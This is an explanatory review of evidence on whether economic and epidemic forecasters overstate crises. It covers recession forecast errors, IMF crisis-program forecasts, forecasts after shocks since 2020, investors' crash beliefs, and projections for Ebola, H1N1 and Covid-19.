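A recession can start before people become alarmed. Dovern and Jannsen's method dates the start of the American recession to January 2008, but the event most people remember as the crisis, the bankruptcy of the investment bank Lehman Brothers, didn't come until September. The period of largest corrections, six to twelve months in, would then run from July 2008 to January 2009, beginning before the bankruptcy and ending after it. An undershoot "at the onset of the recession" may therefore come from a time when few people thought there was a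 crisis, which limits how much we can learn from it about forecasts made in alarm.

### What sorting by outcome builds in

Both studies sort years by outcome, so part of the error in recession years would appear even with the best possible forecasts. Dovern and Jannsen explain this with a small model.

Suppose an economy grows by 2% in a normal year and shrinks by 2% in a recession, that 12% of years are recessions, and that nobody can tell in advance which. The best forecast of average growth is

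0.88 × 2 + 0.12 × (−2) = 1.52%

This forecaster will overestimate growth by 3.52 points in every recession year and underestimate it by 0.48 points in every normal year. The errors average zero over all years, so the forecasts are unbiased. Yet the forecaster's dilemma produces an error in recession years about as large as the 3 to 4 points that Dovern and Jannsen measured at the start of severe recessions, even though no one has made a mistake.

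In the model, an unbiased forecaster is slightly too pessimistic in normal years because they allow for the chance of a recession. The forecasters Dovern and Jannsen studied instead overestimated growth by about 0.1 percentage points in expansion years and about 0.4 points over all years. That fits a forecaster who predicts the most likely course of events and leaves out the chance of a recession. In the example, someone who always forecast 2% would be exactly right in normal years and would overestimate growth by 0.48 points on average.

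This is better evidence of undershooting than the 3 to 4 points, though the number is much smaller. It still depends on the period, because a forecaster with the right odds would look too optimistic in an unlucky one. About 16% of the country-years in this sample were recession years, many of them from one worldwide slump. The average also includes every calm month from 1990 to 2013, so it doesn't measure bias during crises in particular.

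An and colleagues used every year, without sorting them, to test whether the change in a forecast between October and April predicts the next change, between April and October. It wouldn't if forecasters used all their information. In the consensus data, a cut of 1 point tended to precede a further cut of 0.35 points, and increases tended to precede further increases in the same way. For the IMF's forecasts, the figure was 0.21. Sharply reduced forecasts are therefore still too mild on average, even when they sound alarmist, and are likely to be cut further.

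When An and colleagues allowed recession years to differ from other years, they could no longer detect the carry-over in recessions. They concluded that forecasters absorb news faster once a recession is under way. They may be right, which would be good news about crisis forecasts. But this test is less clean than the one without the adjustment, because the adjustment relies on knowing which years became recessions and takes out an extra cut of about 1.6 points that forecasters made in those years.

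### Are forecasters too gloomy about recoveries?

Dovern and Jannsen found the opposite error in recovery years, which they defined as the first year of growth after a recession year. Forecasters underestimated growth in those years by about 0.5 percentage points on average. The error grew as the recession went on, because forecasters kept cutting their predictions for the following year. Forecasts were too low by about 0.2 points before the recovery started and by about 0.6 points after it started. Twelve months into the recovery, the consensus was still too low. After mild recessions, forecasters did not underestimate growth in this way, and six months before the upturn they were too optimistic about it.

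Economists become too pessimistic late, when they underestimate the rebound rather than overstate the slump. This error is much smaller than their error in recession years, which averaged 2.1 points.

Sorting years by their outcome affects this result too. In the middle of a recession, nobody knows whether output will recover or fall again the next year. A sensible forecast gives some weight to both possibilities, so it will look too gloomy whenever a recovery follows. Years in which output falls again are counted separately, as recession years.

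On average, forecasters were still too optimistic about the year after a recession year. Of Dovern and Jannsen's 74 recession years, 29 directly followed another recession year, and forecasts for those 29 overestimated growth by about 2.1 percentage points. Forecasts for the 39 recovery years underestimated growth by about 0.5 points. Combining the two groups, weighted by the number of years in each, gives an average overestimate of about 0.6 points.

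That figure is rough because it mixes forecasts made up to two years ahead with forecasts made in the last month. It also depends heavily on the euro area's debt crisis, since Greece, Ireland, Italy, Portugal and Spain supplied 14 of the 29 repeat years. But it is still evidence against the claim that economists in a slump are too gloomy about what comes next. Forecasts made a full year into the recovery are stronger evidence of excessive gloom. By then forecasters had seen several quarters of growth and the chance of a relapse had presumably shrunk, but their forecasts were still too low.

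### Following forecasts after a shock

A better design would choose a starting event without looking at how things turned out, then track both forecasts and outcomes from that point. *Imperfect Macroeconomic Expectations* (Angeletos, Huo and Sastry, 2020) does this with the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly panel of about 40 American experts, from the end of 1968 to the end of 2017.

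They studied shocks, meaning movements in the economy that its own recent history doesn't predict. They used a statistical model of about ten economic series to identify the kind of shock that accounts for most of the rise and fall of unemployment over the business cycle, and did the same for inflation. Then they estimated the typical paths of unemployment and of the median forecast for three quarters ahead, over the five years after such a shock. The gap between the two paths at each date is the forecast error.

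Unemployment peaked about three quarters after an adverse shock and returned to normal after about three years. Unemployment forecasts made in the quarter of the shock rose by less than unemployment did at every horizon up to a year ahead. Later forecasts stayed high after unemployment had begun to fall. Inflation forecasts followed the same pattern. In the version published in 2021, Angeletos and colleagues write that expectations "underreact initially but overshoot later on."

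For unemployment, the forecast error changed sign between four and five quarters after the shock, depending on the method of estimation. Those dates refer to the quarter being forecast, and the experts had made the forecasts three quarters earlier. So forecasts made in the first quarter or two after the shock undershot, and later ones overshot. For inflation, the error changed sign after six to eight quarters, so the switch came with forecasts made roughly three and a half to five quarters after the shock.

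This pattern of early underreaction and later overreaction explains a contradiction in earlier research. When the median unemployment forecast rose by 1 point, unemployment later came in about 0.74 points above the new forecast, which looks like underreaction. But forecasts also tended to be too high when unemployment or inflation was already high, which looks like overreaction. Angeletos and colleagues show that each test averages over the whole path after a shock, but the test based on revisions gives more weight to the early part and the test based on current levels gives more weight to the later part.

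The result held in a second panel of professional forecasters, in data from 1984 onward, and for other shocks, including jumps in the price of oil. There are some weak points:

- The published ranges around the estimates cover only one standard error in each direction, so the overshoot is less certain than the smooth curves suggest.
- For inflation, a simpler way of identifying the shocks gave only very weak evidence of an overshoot.
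- The method treats good and bad shocks as mirror images. Forecasters who stay too gloomy after bad news and too cheerful after good news would produce the same curves, so the study can't show a special lean toward catastrophe.
- Most of the shocks were ordinary. Few would count as acute crises.

Ordinary shocks may also explain why the switch comes so much earlier here than in the recession studies, where forecasts for severe slumps were still too mild after a year. A typical shock fades, so a forecaster who expects it to last will overshoot. In severe recessions, the damage lasts longer than usual. Six months into a downturn, a forecaster doesn't know which kind it is. A forecast that trouble will last a little longer than usual will look too pessimistic in data on ordinary shocks but well judged in data on severe recessions.

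Kučinskas and Peters (2018), in *Measuring Biases in Expectation Formation*, also followed forecast errors after shocks, and found that inflation forecasters underreact to shocks that hit the whole economy. That supports the early undershoot. *Do Professional Forecasters Make the Same Systematic Forecast Errors Over Time?* reports on a working paper, co-written by the economist Roman Frydman, which found that two standard measures of forecasters' errors change over time. An average over 50 years may therefore not describe any particular decade very well.

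### Countries that needed an IMF loan

The IMF lends to governments that can't pay their bills, and when it approves a loan, its staff forecast the country's economy for that same year. These forecasts are almost ideal for testing whether economists overstate recessions, because countries are included in the sample for getting a loan during a crisis, regardless of what happened next.

Eicher, Kuenzel and colleagues (2018), in *Forecasts in Times of Crises*, studied 156 such programs in 84 countries since 2002. They compared the IMF's forecasts of 29 variables with the values it recorded at the end of each program. Forecasts of real (inflation-adjusted) growth, prices and government revenue showed no average bias, but forecasts of six other variables did. The IMF overestimated growth in nominal GDP, which is output before adjusting for inflation, and underestimated growth in government spending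 and in the current account, a country's balance of trade and income with the rest of the world. Its forecasts of public investment, private investment and net transfers from abroad were also biased.

The direction of the bias therefore depends on the variable. Forecasts of real growth, the variable closest to how bad a crisis will get, were not biased in either direction. Eicher and colleagues suggest that the low forecasts for the current account and spending may reflect caution about lending in a crisis.

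Some of these results did not hold up in later work. Eicher and Rollinson, in *The Accuracy of IMF Crises Nowcasts*, note that the version of the study published in 2019 found no bias in forecasts of nominal GDP. They then corrected errors in the IMF's database, replaced its provisional outcomes with official final figures, and extended the sample to 602 programs from 1992 to 2019. They again found no average bias in forecasts of real growth, but the IMF was too optimistic where it predicted a strong recovery and too pessimistic where it predicted a weak one.

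The effect was largest in low-income countries without very high inflation, where each extra point of predicted growth came with only about 0.6 points of actual growth. Predicted and actual growth matched at about 5%, so a country for which the IMF predicted no growth would typically grow by about 2%, and one for which it predicted 8% would grow by a little under 7%. Eicher and Rollinson found neither problem in the other countries without very high inflation, which made up about 42% of the sample.

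This is the clearest sign of overstatement in the economic evidence, and it concerns the bleakest forecasts for the poorest countries. Alarm need not be the cause, since random error in the forecasts would have the same effect. In either case, a reader can correct for it by moving an extreme forecast some way back toward the average.

The IMF overestimated real growth for programs approved in the twelve months after the Lehman bankruptcy, the largest acute crisis in the sample, even though its staff knew by then that a global crisis had begun. Eicher and Rollinson found that it also overestimated real growth for low-income countries that took loans during the Asian financial crisis of 1997.

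Program forecasts also assume that the government will carry out the loan's conditions. If governments often fell short, the forecasts would look too optimistic for reasons unrelated to the forecasters' judgment. Eicher and Rollinson repeated their tests without the programs that governments or the IMF had cancelled, and the results stayed the same. This is reassuring, but it doesn't rule out an effect from programs that ran to the end with many conditions unmet.

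For current-year growth, the larger sample doesn't support the view of many IMF critics that the fund is generally too optimistic. In April 2026, during the IMF's first review of loan conditions since the pandemic, a panelist at a meeting recorded in Bretton Woods Project's *The IMF Review of Conditionality* (2026) listed over-optimism among the recurring problems. The critics may still be right about forecasts several years ahead, which neither study tested.

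### Direction by phase

Early in a recession, economists tend to forecast too mild a downturn. Four kinds of evidence point this way: one forecast cut tends to follow another, forecasters respond slowly to identified shocks, the IMF was too optimistic after Lehman, and forecasts for recession years were too mild, although hindsight inflates those last errors. Economists probably do underestimate recessions, but by less than the 3 to 4 points people usually quote.

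Near the trough, forecasts of the current year are close to right. By October of a recession year, the average error had fallen to 0.4 points and the consensus was predicting about as many recessions as occurred, though most of the year was already over. Forecasters still misjudge how long the trouble will last, but the evidence conflicts on the direction of the error. They expect it to last too long after ordinary shocks, but in severe recessions they expected it to end too soon.

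Forecasts made during a recovery are probably too pessimistic by about half a percentage point of growth, but only after severe recessions. Once output is rising again, readers can reasonably expect the next few forecasts to go up.

Whether these errors amount to bias depends on what forecasters could have known. Bianchi, Ludvigson and Ma count an error as a distortion only if forecasters systematically gave the wrong weight to relevant information available at the time. By that standard, a forecast made in April that misses the next year's recession may not be biased, but one that is still too low a year into a recovery probably is.

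These averages come from a small number of separate crises. Of the 153 recessions An and colleagues studied, 40 happened in 2009, during one worldwide financial crisis.

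## Were economic forecasts made just after sudden shocks too gloomy?

Most forecasts of output and jobs made just after sudden shocks since 2020 were too gloomy. Official forecasters and surveyed economists expected deeper slumps than occurred, though they expected too little inflation. The recession panel studies found that growth forecasts were too optimistic, perhaps partly because many of the forecasts they used were made before anyone had noticed a recession.

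### Hurricanes and earthquakes

Natural disasters are a clean test of how forecasters react to surprise, since economists cannot predict events like earthquakes. In *Expectation Formation Following Large Unexpected Shocks* (2017), Baker, McElroy and Sheng matched consensus forecasts for 54 countries with a register of more than 15,000 disasters. They kept sudden events, such as storms and earthquakes, that passed a threshold for deaths, people affected or damage, and gave more weight to those that caused a jump in newspaper coverage.

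In an ordinary month, when the consensus forecast for next year's growth in the G7 countries fell by 1 percentage point, it typically had to fall about another 0.56 points to match the eventual outcome. In months with a disaster, that gap was about half as large, and after the most heavily reported disasters it was close to zero. The improvement came from forecasters who often skip the monthly survey. Disasters prompted them to update their old forecasts, which brought them closer to both the consensus and the outcome. Forecasters who reported nearly every month were no more likely to revise than usual, and their accuracy hardly changed.

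So alarming news made the average forecast more accurate. But Baker and colleagues measured the size of the errors and did not report whether the remaining errors leaned toward pessimism. They also counted events that caused as little as $10 million in damage, which is negligible for a G7 economy.

*How do Macroeconomic Expectations React to Extreme Weather Shocks?* (Martinez, 2025) covers two decades of tropical storms that hit the United States. After a storm as costly as Hurricane Katrina, which did damage worth almost 1% of a year's GDP, business economists cut their growth forecasts by more than twice as much in total as they did immediately. An earlier version with fuller estimates, *The Expected Dynamic Macroeconomic Impacts of Tropical Cyclone Shocks* (Martinez, 2022), put the immediate cut to annualized growth in the current quarter at 0.51 percentage points and the total at 1.16.

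If economists usually need to cut their forecasts a second time, their first cut is too small by their own later standard. They may have been waiting for better information, because early damage estimates for the largest storms were mostly too low. Martinez's finding depends heavily on two hurricanes, Katrina and Harvey. It can be reconciled with the finding that forecasters update faster after disasters, because that finding is about the consensus, which improves when inattentive forecasters start updating again, while Martinez followed individual firms.

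Martinez didn't compare the forecasts with actual growth, so the second cut may have gone too far. One hint that it did is that private economists expected only a partial recovery after three quarters, while the staff of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, expected a full recovery within two.

### Larger shocks since 2020

Even Katrina didn't threaten the whole American economy. Shocks that do are rare, and a fair list of them must be chosen without regard to how they turned out. In *When Bad News Breeds Bias*, Geiger, Sterghides and Zachariadis (2025) picked the months in which expected volatility in European share prices was at least 1.65 standard deviations above its average. Between January 2020 and February 2025, their rule selects several months of the Covid-19 pandemic and March 2022, just after Russia invaded Ukraine.

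The table also includes the inflation surge of 2021, the recession fears of late 2022, the US tariffs of April 2025 and the US-Iran war of 2026. The choice of the recession fears is the most open to hindsight bias, because they became famous after no recession came. Where statisticians later revised an outcome, the table uses the first official estimate.

| Shock | Forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
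| Covid-19 | UK GDP in 2020: −12.8% (Office for Budget Responsibility, April 2020) | −9.9% | Overshoot |
| Covid-19 | UK unemployment, second quarter of 2020: 10% (same source) | About 4% | Overshoot |
| Covid-19 | US GDP, end of 2019 to end of 2020: −5.6% (Congressional Budget Office, April 2020) | −2.5% | Overshoot |
| Covid-19 | US unemployment, third quarter of 2020: 16% (same source) | 8.8% | Overshoot |
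| Inflation surge | UK inflation, end of 2022: 3.4% (Bank of England, November 2021) | 10.5% | Undershoot |
| Invasion of Ukraine | Russian GDP in 2022: −8.5% (IMF, April 2022) | −2.1% | Overshoot |
| Invasion of Ukraine | UK inflation, last quarter of 2022: just over 10% (Bank of England, May 2022) | 10.8% | Slight undershoot |
| Recession fears | UK GDP in 2023: about −1.5% (Bank of England, November 2022) | +0.1% | Overshoot |
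| Recession fears | US recession within a year: 63% (*Wall Street Journal* survey, October 2022) | None | One case can't show |
| US tariffs | World growth in 2025: 2.8% (IMF, April 2025) | 3.5% | Overshoot |
| US tariffs | US recession within a year: 45% (*Wall Street Journal* survey, April 2025) | None | One case can't show |
| US-Iran war | World growth in 2026: 3.1% (IMF, April 2026) | 3.1% (IMF forecast, October 2026) | None so far |
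| US-Iran war | US recession within a year: 33% (*Wall Street Journal* survey, April 2026) | Open until April 2027 | Too early |

All five output forecasts with a known outcome were too gloomy, but this is weaker evidence of bias because two of them concern the same pandemic. The recession probabilities are even weaker evidence. If 63% and 45% were the right probabilities, and the two cases were independent, there was a 20% chance that neither recession would happen.

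Some of the gloom may also reflect forecasters' usual pessimism. According to MNI, a financial news service, the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), the British government's official forecaster, found in 2025 that it had underestimated growth one year ahead by 0.4 percentage points on average since 2010. Other British forecasters had a similar record. An average error of that size is too small to explain the misses in the table, but it means that a slightly gloomy British forecast isn't necessarily the result of a crisis.

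### Spring 2020

On 11 March 2020, the day the World Health Organization declared a pandemic, the OBR forecast that the British economy would grow by 1.1% that year. Its staff had prepared the forecast before anyone understood the scale of the pandemic, according to the OBR's *Forecast evaluation report* (2026). On 14 April, the OBR published the figures in the table, which included a 35% fall in GDP in the second quarter (Chu 2020, *Coronavirus lockdown could see 35% hit to UK GDP, Treasury forecaster warns*). The actual fall was about 20%. An analyst who dates the crisis from 11 March will therefore find the OBR far too optimistic, and one who dates it from the lockdown on 23 March will find it too gloomy.

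OBR (2020) called the April figures a scenario, so they were not strictly a forecast. The scenario assumed three months of heavy restrictions followed by three months of return to normal. Restrictions lasted much longer, on and off into 2021, yet output fell by less in 2020 than the scenario implied. Given its assumptions, the scenario therefore overestimated the fall by more than the table suggests.

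The OBR's April scenario was too gloomy about the depth of the slump but too hopeful about the recovery, with GDP returning to its pre-crisis path by early 2021. As the Resolution Foundation noted, the OBR reduced its estimate of the second-quarter fall to 21% in July but expected a much slower recovery, with output regaining its earlier peak only at the end of 2022. GDP ended up between that central scenario and a more optimistic one, so the July scenario was somewhat too gloomy about how long the slump would last.

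### How much was due to government support?

Official forecasters usually assume that policy will stay as announced, so their crisis forecasts tend to be too gloomy when governments later provide more help. Governments spent enormous sums after the first forecasts in 2020, but whether this explains the forecast errors depends on when each government announced its support.

In Britain the main measure was furlough, under which the state paid most of the wages of employees who had no work. The government announced it on 20 March, more than three weeks before the OBR's April scenario. Unemployment was about 4% in the second quarter, compared with 10% in the scenario. Later extensions of furlough can explain little of that gap, because the original scheme ran to the end of May. The OBR knew about the scheme but seems to have underestimated how many jobs it would preserve. Lockdown also hid some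 joblessness, because official statistics count people as unemployed only if they are looking for work.

Later support explains much more of the July error. The OBR's central scenario that month was that unemployment would peak at 11.9% in late 2020, after furlough was due to close. The government extended the scheme in November, and unemployment peaked at a little over 5%. The difference between the two peaks is roughly 2.3 million people, and nearly 4 million jobs were still on furlough at the end of the year. The OBR says the smaller rise was "likely partly" due to the extensions and other labor market support.

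In the United States, the Congressional Budget Office predicted 16% unemployment for the third quarter of 2020, but the actual rate was 8.8%. Congress had already passed its $2 trillion relief law in March, before the forecast. The next package of similar importance came in December, too late to explain the difference. Most people who had lost jobs in April were on temporary layoff, and employers took many of them back sooner than forecasters expected.

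In *How well did economic models perform in the COVID-19 economic crisis?*, Kelly compared forecasts from May 2020 with later figures for 19 economies that produce about 80% of world output. Most did better than forecast, and the outlook worsened only for India, Russia, Brazil and Indonesia. Kelly blames economists for failing to allow for the scale of stimulus, and notes that countries which spent more per person tended to beat their forecasts by more.

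That comparison supports the explanation only loosely. Kelly's stimulus totals run to December 2020 and include money that governments had already promised by May. Richer countries could also spend more and move more work online, so wealth could account for both the spending and the resilience. Part of the comparison is also with forecasts made in February 2021, before the outcome was known. The strongest result may be that the outcome fell within the range of published scenarios for 17 of the 19 countries. Kelly's center at the University of Cambridge had published four scenarios for each country, from mild to severe.

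Support that governments announced later therefore explains much of the error for late 2020 and beyond. For the spring and summer, forecasters mostly misjudged how well economies would respond to support already announced.

### Sanctions, tariffs and oil

The IMF published its forecast for Russia less than two months after the invasion, when Western governments had just frozen much of the Russian central bank's reserves. High oil and gas prices then supported Russia's export income, and its government raised spending. The recession forecasts of late 2022 came later in the crisis, eight months after the invasion, when central banks were raising interest rates quickly. Their excess gloom resembles what some researchers find in forecasts made well after ordinary shocks.

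The 2025 overshoot happened partly because the shock shrank. The IMF based its April forecast on the tariffs that President Trump had announced by 4 April. *World Economic Outlook, October 2025* (IMF, 2025) reports that later deals tempered some of the extremes, and by then the IMF had raised its estimate for 2025 to 3.2%. Al-Monitor's *IMF upgrades 2026 growth forecast but warns of 'split' outlook* (2026) gives the latest figure, 3.5%. The World Bank, which measures world growth differently, cut its forecast for 2025 from 2.7% in January to 2.3% in June. Growth came in at about 2.7%, according to NL4WorldBank's *Global economic resilience masks an uneven growth outlook*, so the forecast made before the tariffs was more accurate than the one that accounted for them.

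The shock from the Iran war, by contrast, turned out worse than forecasters had assumed. In April 2026 the IMF cut its growth forecast for the year by only 0.2 points, to 3.1%. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* explains that this "reference forecast" assumed the disruption would fade by mid-2026, and The Jerusalem Post reports that it assumed oil would average $82 a barrel. The IMF also published an adverse scenario with growth of 2.5%, and its chief economist said the same day that the world was somewhere between the two.

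The conflict dragged on, and by October the IMF was assuming an average oil price of $95.74 for the year (IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026)). Yet its growth forecast was 3.1%, the same as in April, after a dip to 3.0% in July. Lawder (2026) reports in *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* that strong investment in AI had offset the energy shock. The April forecast has held up because it underestimated both the oil price and AI investment, and the two errors canceled. Economists who had correctly foreseen the oil price would probably have forecast weaker growth and been too pessimistic.

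In both cases forecasters seem to have overestimated how much damage a given shock would do. This is a different mistake from expecting the shock itself to get worse, which the IMF did not do in April 2026.

### Inflation after bad news

Professional forecasters made the opposite error on prices and underestimated inflation. In November 2021, with British inflation already rising, the Bank of England expected it to fall back to 3.4% by the end of 2022. It was 10.5%, or 9.2% on a broader index that includes homeowners' housing costs. Much of the error came from Russia's invasion of Ukraine three months after the forecast, which the Bank could not have included in its central forecast.

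The OBR's March 2022 forecast took the invasion into account, and its errors went in both directions. It took energy prices from financial markets, as it normally does, and gas later cost about 40% less than traders had expected. It also assumed that knock-on effects, such as workers winning higher wages, would add 25% to the direct effect of energy on inflation, but the true figure was closer to 50%. A year later it was still underestimating inflation, forecasting only 0.6% for 2024–25, when the outcome was 2.4%.

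The Bank of England overshot once, in August 2022, when it forecast inflation of about 13% for the last quarter of the year. The outcome was 10.8%. The government capped household energy bills in September, so this is a clearer case than spring 2020 of a forecast proving too severe because support was announced after it.

Households tend toward pessimism about prices more consistently. Geiger and colleagues used monthly surveys from 12 euro-area countries between 2004 and 2025 to compare the inflation people expected in 12 months with the actual rate. After most of the shocks they studied, expectations rose relative to actual inflation. After the invasion of Ukraine, inflation rose significantly in eight of the 12 countries, and in six of those eight, household expectations rose by more than inflation did.

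Households also expected higher inflation after events that didn't cause it. After the global fall in share prices in August 2015, people's inflation expectations rose relative to actual inflation in most of the countries, even though the event tended to lower inflation in five of them. Geiger and colleagues conclude that many people associate any bad news with inflation. The European debt crisis was an exception, with forecasts becoming more accurate in many countries. Each shock covers only a month or a few months, so other events at the time could have influenced the answers.

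Economists surveyed during the Iran war cut their odds of a US recession from 33% to 25% between April and July 2026, and raised their forecast for inflation over the year from 3.2% to 3.4%. These figures come from *华尔街日报调查：美伊战争对美经济冲击低于预期* (2026), a summary of the *Wall Street Journal* survey by the Chinese financial news site 金融界. If the revisions were in the right direction, the April forecasts were too gloomy about growth and too low for inflation, the same pattern as other professional forecasts.

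### Investors' fear of a crash

Investors are a useful comparison with economists because researchers have asked them directly how likely a disaster is. In *Crash Beliefs from Investor Surveys* (2016), Goetzmann, Kim and Shiller used 26 years of American surveys that asked for the probability of a catastrophic crash, like those of 28 October 1929 and 19 October 1987, in the next six months. The average answer was about 19% and the median was 10%.

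The Dow Jones index of US shares fell by 12.8% in a single day in the 1929 crash and by 22.6% in the 1987 one. The only other one-day fall of at least 12.8% was on 16 March 2020, so about 1.5% of six-month periods between 1929 and 2025 contained such a fall. None happened in the survey years, 1989 to 2015. If the chance in each six months had really been 10%, the probability of no crash in all 52 periods would have been about 0.4%. Some investors probably had a slower slump in mind, which is more common, and people who think something unlikely often say 10% because it is a round number. Even so, the typical answer looks several times too high.

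That bias exists in calm years too. Goetzmann and his co-authors also found that investors gave higher probabilities of a crash after market falls, bad financial news, and earthquakes near where they lived. Earthquakes have no bearing on the odds of a crash, so this is good evidence that fear alone can raise a stated probability.

For *Inside the Mind of a Stock Market Crash* (2020), Giglio and colleagues surveyed clients of the investment firm Vanguard on 11 and 12 March 2020, after US shares had fallen by more than 20%. Respondents thought further extreme falls were more likely than clients had a month earlier, though their expectations for the next ten years barely changed. Shares were more than 40% higher a year later, which makes the fear look excessive, but the Dow first fell 12.9% in one day, four days after the survey closed.

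Each of the three crash days followed other steep falls within the previous two weeks. The 1.5% base rate is therefore too low just after a plunge, and it was reasonable for investors to give a higher probability, though three cases are too few to show how much higher it should have been.

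## Do epidemic forecasts overstate the eventual toll?

Forecasters do not consistently overstate the toll of an epidemic. Most projections of the 2014 Ebola epidemic in West Africa were far too high, but forecasts from surveys taken in the first weeks of Covid-19 were far too low. Forecasts for a few weeks ahead tend to be too low while cases climb and too high around the peak. Unemployment forecasts similarly go from too mild to too severe after an ordinary economic shock.

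### The case against the modelers

BI Norwegian Business School (2020) published an article on 14 May warning companies about "over-pessimism". Its author had looked for a widely reported pandemic model from the past 50 years "that was not wildly off in a pessimistic direction" and found none. The author argued that if modelers' errors were random, about half their predictions would have been too low.

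The evidence is mainly four forecasts that the article attributes to Neil Ferguson, an epidemiologist at Imperial College London: 2.2 million Covid-19 deaths in the United States, 550,000 in Britain, 200 million deaths from bird flu and up to 50,000 from mad cow disease. By the article's count, bird flu had killed 440 people and mad cow disease about 200.

None of the four figures was Ferguson's estimate of the likely toll. The Covid-19 figures were for an epidemic in which governments did nothing and nobody changed their behavior. The 200 million came from a 2005 remark to a newspaper, in which Ferguson scaled up the toll of the 1918 flu to today's population to show what a similar pandemic could do. The 50,000 was the top of a range that began at 50, and the outcome was near the bottom of that range.

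When Ferguson did estimate the likely toll of Covid-19, his number was far too low. On 25 March 2020, two days after Britain locked down, he told a parliamentary committee that deaths were unlikely to exceed 20,000. Hospital deaths alone passed that number a month later. The article also underestimated the disease, placing its death rates within the range of a bad flu season. By the end of the year the United States had reported 336,802 deaths, about nine times the average annual toll of seasonal flu.

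The search was also skewed, because the most frightening numbers get the most coverage and a search limited to widely reported models will mostly find worst cases. Even unbiased forecasts can be too high more often than too low, because a correct forecast of the mean includes rare disasters and so exceeds the toll of most outbreaks.

### Worst cases read as forecasts

The British government's figures for the 2009 flu pandemic show how a worst case can come to be treated as a failed prediction. The new strain of H1N1 flu appeared in April. On 16 July, England's chief medical officer, Liam Donaldson, published planning figures for the health service, with a worst case of 65,000 deaths in the UK. Newspapers led with that number. The government cut the worst case to 19,000 in September and to 1,000 in October. According to Deirdre Hine's official review of the response, published in 2010, there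 were 457 deaths.

The figure of 65,000 deaths was meant as a ceiling, so a lower toll doesn't prove it wrong, but a ceiling can still be too high to be useful. This one was about 140 times the actual toll. Officials had assumed that 30% of the population would fall ill and that 0.35% of those people would die. In December 2009, Donaldson and colleagues estimated in the *BMJ* that the virus had killed about 0.026% of the people in England who fell ill. The assumed death rate was therefore about 13 times too high, and most of the remaining gap was because fewer people fell ill than officials had assumed.

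Early in an outbreak, estimates of the death rate are often too high. Doctors see the sickest patients first, and nobody counts the people who recover at home. Dividing known deaths by known cases therefore inflates the rate, even when forecasters aren't alarmed. Their forecast of the total toll can still be too low, because missing the mild cases also leads them to underestimate how far the disease has spread.

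### Ebola in West Africa

The Ebola projections are harder to defend. They were also conditional, since they assumed no new control measures, but nearly all of them were far too high. Uekermann, Simonsen and Sneppen (2019), in *Exploring the contribution of exposure heterogeneity*, list several from late summer and autumn 2014. One put the worst case at 80,000 cases or more by the end of the year, and another suggested that the total could pass 140,000. A third gave a worst case of 170,000 for a single Liberian county and a best case of 40,000, which assumed much stronger control efforts. The final count for all three badly affected countries was 28,610.

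Guinea reported the outbreak on 23 March 2014, so these projections came about five months into the crisis, a few weeks before new cases peaked around the start of October. Publication delayed them further. Among the papers Chretien and colleagues reviewed, those with forecasts came out a median of 50 days after their latest data.

Most of the overshoot came from assuming that early growth would continue. Suppose an epidemic had 1,000 new cases in the past two weeks, and each patient infects 1.5 others about two weeks later. If that rate never changes, new cases multiply by 1.5 every two weeks. Suppose instead that the rate falls by 10% every two weeks, from 1.5 to 1.35, then 1.22 and so on, as people avoid the sick and bury the dead more safely.

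| Weeks ahead | Total new cases, fixed rate | Total new cases, falling rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 3,750 | 3,525 | 1.1 |
| 8 | 12,200 | 8,700 | 1.4 |
| 12 | 31,200 | 13,700 | 2.3 |
| 20 | 170,000 | 18,200 | 9.3 |

For the first month the two epidemics are almost identical, so case counts can't show which one is under way. After 20 weeks the fixed-rate projection is nine times too high.

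Errors in estimating the rate also push the average up. Over 20 weeks, a fixed rate of 1.3 produces about 55,000 cases, 1.5 about 170,000, and 1.7 about 487,000. If the true rate is 1.5, a guess that is 0.2 too low undershoots by about 115,000 cases, while one that is 0.2 too high overshoots by about 317,000.

Published findings fit this arithmetic. Chretien and colleagues found that the typical percentage error grew by 29% for each extra week a forecast looked ahead. At that rate, an eight-week forecast would have about six times the error of a one-week forecast. Error fell by 14% for each week later in the outbreak that a forecast was made. Models with damping, such as a rate that decays over time, had errors about 90% smaller than those without.

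That last figure is from an epidemic that slowed down. If it hadn't, damping would have made forecasts worse. In September 2014, the largest earlier Ebola outbreak had 425 cases, so a forecaster who relied on past outbreaks would have predicted far too few.

### Why the epidemic slowed

If the international response slowed the epidemic, the projections may have been right about what would have happened without it. They may also have been self-defeating, by helping to prompt that response. Chowell, Viboud and colleagues (2017), in *Perspectives on model forecasts of the 2014–2015 Ebola epidemic in West Africa*, think the dire early estimates probably did prompt the strong response.

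But they also found that growth was slowing before any large-scale intervention. In Guéckédou, the Guinean district where the epidemic probably began, growth was already slower than exponential by April 2014. Growth was also slower than exponential in most districts during their first few rounds of infection. National totals hid this because outbreaks in newly infected districts made up for the slowing in older ones. Modelers outside the official response couldn't see the pattern because district figures became public only in November.

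Uekermann and colleagues tested another explanation, that the virus ran out of people at unusually high risk. Their model, with a small high-risk group, a large low-risk group and no interventions, reproduced the rise and fall in cases fairly well, but only if the high-risk group faced more than 1,000 times the ordinary risk. Health workers, the obvious candidates for that group, faced about 100 times the ordinary risk. The researchers concluded that changes in behavior and control measures probably caused much of the decline.

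So the "no new measures" condition explains only part of the overshoot. People in affected villages became more careful without waiting for foreign help, and a projection that left this out was wrong even under that condition.

Forecasts for Western Area, the part of Sierra Leone that includes the capital, Freetown, show the same error at short range. In *Assessing the performance of real-time epidemic forecasts*, Funk, Camacho and colleagues (2019) scored their own weekly forecasts on a scale from −1, where all the forecast probability lies below the outcome, to +1, where all of it lies above. Their best model's score rose from 0.13 one week ahead to 0.44 five weeks ahead, so it overestimated more at longer range. The model held the infection rate at its latest value, while the actual rate fell from 1.3 in early November to 0.6 in early January.

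The same researchers also ran simpler statistical models that left out how the disease spreads, and these tended to forecast too few cases. Since the data and the researchers were the same, the direction of the error depended on the type of model rather than on the researchers' mood. Alarm could still influence which models people build or publish.

### The first weeks of Covid-19

Recchia and colleagues surveyed 140 UK experts and 2,086 members of the public, nearly all of them between 7 and 12 April 2020, about two weeks into the first lockdown. The table gives the median answers to their four questions.

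| Quantity | Experts | Public | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths by the end of 2020 | 30,000 | 20,000 | 75,346 |
| UK infections by the end of 2020 | 4 million | 250,000 | 6.4 million |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 9.5 | 40 | 11.8 |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, worldwide | 10 | 50 | 4.55 |

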